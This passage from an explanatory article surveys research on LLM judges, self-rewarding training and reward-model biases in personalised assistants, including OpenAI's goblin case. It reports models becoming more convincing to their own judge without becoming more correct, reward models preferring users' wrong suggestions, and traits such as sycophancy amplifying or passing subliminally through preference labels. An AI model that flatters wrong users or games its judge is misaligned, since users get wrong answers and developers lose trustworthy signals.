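The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was separate from the models in training, but it had also written the chosen answers. It may have recognised a trait most easily when a model expressed it the way GLM would. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

The trained characters persisted in one test where the original model gave an ordinary answer, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier identified the intended persona in the continuation with an F1 score of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the reflections and conversations in step 5, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

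The effects on other abilities are less clear. Maiya and colleagues report that only the harmful persona caused notable losses on standard benchmarks. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 47% with both the loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing. Persona-prompted teachers may also pass on weaker instruction-following. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that assigning a role made answers more expert in most of the eight models tested, but reduced strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in all of them. Those roles were mostly professions, and Maiya and colleagues did not test instruction-following, so it is not known whether their models learned the same weakness.

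### How one persona's reward reached other users

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for one persona changed a model's behaviour more widely. OpenAI used the reward during training to encourage the playful "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

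The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

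OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from an LLM judge, a reward model or something else. The case is still a warning for anyone who trains a model to satisfy one group of users. A reward for short answers, applied only when the model writes for people like Ines, could also shorten the plans it writes for Tomas.

### Whether errors compound

Repeated training could strengthen an error if each new model inherits the last one's preferences and then applies them as a judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of such loops. They define the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as the model's own log-probability of writing it:

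reward(y) = log P(y given x).

The model therefore gives its highest reward to the answer it is most likely to write. Suppose it can write only two plans, the long one with probability 60% and the short one with 40%. If training gives equal weight to raising the reward and staying close to the previous model, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The long plan's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

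Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, and that error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But they define failure as a model giving its own most likely answer a probability of 50% or less, so success means internal consistency. If a model's most likely answer to a mathematics problem is usually right, becoming more consistent will make it more accurate. The calculation uses no facts about the reader, so the model in the example would come to write the long plan for both Ines and Tomas.

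Real self-rewarding systems usually prompt the model for a score, which may differ from its log-probability. The theory also doesn't apply to training on unselected outputs. If a model writes the long plan 60% of the time, a new model trained to imitate those answers should also write it about 60% of the time.

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

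| What each new model learned | Where its training started | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate its predecessor's answers | The original model | The trait persisted or faded |
| To imitate its predecessor's documents | The original model | The trait persisted or faded, with amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| To prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's | The predecessor | The trait often grew |
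| To prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's | The original model | The trait mostly did not grow |

Amplification through imitation was fragile. When the researchers repeated one successful run ten times with different random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. When traits did grow this way, the answers usually became less coherent, and some turned into strings of emojis. Preference training that continued from the previous model was more worrying, because traits grew under many settings and the answers stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences became much shorter.

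Like that last case, self-rewarding training continues from the previous model, but Roe and colleagues did not use a judge to choose the preferred answers. They always labelled the newer model's answers as better. A real judge's verdicts would probably be less uniform, and the answers may differ less in self-rewarding training because both come from the same model. The experiments show that a constant preference can compound, but they do not measure how often a judge's verdicts are constant enough for that to happen.

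*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a model directly on its own verdicts. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and the researchers treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Because the same model wrote and judged the arguments, training changed the judge too.

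| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Verdicts on people's arguments that changed with the order | 29.9% | 38.5% |

After training, the model was more consistent when it made moral choices but less consistent when it judged arguments. It was no better at resisting a user's point of view. On pairs of arguments where it gave stable verdicts both before and after training, it agreed with people about 82% of the time in both cases. Its judging had therefore become noisier, but there was no sign that its stable verdicts had become more biased.

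The model's writing did shift towards what the judge rewarded. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured, and the model used them more often. Its answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078, despite a penalty for length. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it could not counteract an increase that all eight shared. A developer who used the same kind of penalty to keep answers short for Ines could miss the same drift.

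De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training once and never used an outside judge for the reward, so their results cannot separate the effects of self-judging from those of rewarding good arguments in general.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models, with their reasoning suppressed, on their own verdicts about school-level math problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Taste has no answer key, so a developer could easily mistake a similar rise in acceptance for better personalization.

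Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that labels from a biased judge can also pass on traits unrelated to the content being judged.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Replacing the model's own verdicts with a reward model's scores introduces other biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four near the top of a public leaderboard and one older. They also tried a simple repair for each bias, which was to find a direction associated with it in the reward model's activations and remove it before the model calculated its score.

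| Bias | Finding | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them even when they were correct | Reduced the bias |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began by expressing doubt | Reduced the bias |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option | Reduced the bias in three models |
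| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | No improvement without losing useful agreement or other costs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, averaging about 0.1 and reaching 0.4 for some styles | Classed as too complex for this repair |

The agreement test included only questions that the reward model had answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The errors therefore came from the suggestion, not from a lack of knowledge. Training a model on such scores could teach it to agree with users who are wrong.

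Developers had trained the newer models to stop favouring long answers, but this training overcorrected several of them, which ended up preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones. The repair reduces this problem when the goal is a correct answer. When the goal is to match personal taste, a length-neutral reward model suits neither Ines nor Tomas, because each has a preference about length that the score should reflect.

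The repair's practical benefit was also small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Comparing the remedies

An outside judge removes the advantage a model gives its own writing, and freezing that judge stops it from changing during training. Neither step removes tastes that many models share. In Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that self-training had produced, and training against the panel did not solve the problem. In the best-of-16 example, an outside judge might reduce the pull of the writer's taste from 1.06 standard deviations to 0.5 while leaving the user's gain at 0.53. Raising that gain requires a judge that has more information about the user or uses its information better.

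Roe and colleagues' results support restarting from the original model in each round of training. Restarting limits how far a preference can build up, but it doesn't correct a preference that was wrong for the user in the first round.

An explicit rubric is easier to revise than an unstated standard because people can read what the judge is supposed to reward. Maiya and colleagues, for example, revised their descriptions of each character after testing early models. But a rubric does not control everything a judge rewards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their judge 15 dimensions of argument quality, and using "must" and "should" still led to higher rewards. Developers can test a rubric by reversing one criterion and checking whether the selected answers change.

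First-person checks measure the outcome directly. A developer can show users the selected draft beside a randomly chosen one, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. Under the assumptions of the best-of-16 example, a user would choose the selected draft about 65% of the time if r were 0.3, and about 35% if r were −0.3. The developer would need about 85 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% from a coin flip at the usual 5% significance level. That many are easy to collect from a large group but a lot to ask of one person. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, since those on Personalized RewardBench only weakly predicted how useful a reward model was for selection or training. As with confidence thresholds, an average over all users can hide people like Ines, so the developer also needs to break the results down by taste.

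Reporting whose preference the judge applied lets other people check its verdicts against that preference, though it does not improve the verdicts themselves. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing Claude's constitution, which is that readers can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. OpenAI could trace the goblins partly because the Nerdy personality had its own reward signal. For selection among drafts, Landesberg recommends reporting the correlation within prompts, the share of ties and the share of the possible gain achieved. A developer of a personalized assistant would also need to state whose choices supplied the labels, what profile the judge received, and whether the judge and the writer were the same model. A running app, for example, could report that its judge chose from 16 plans using each runner's past choices, and give separate results for runners who usually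 pick short plans and those who usually pick long ones.
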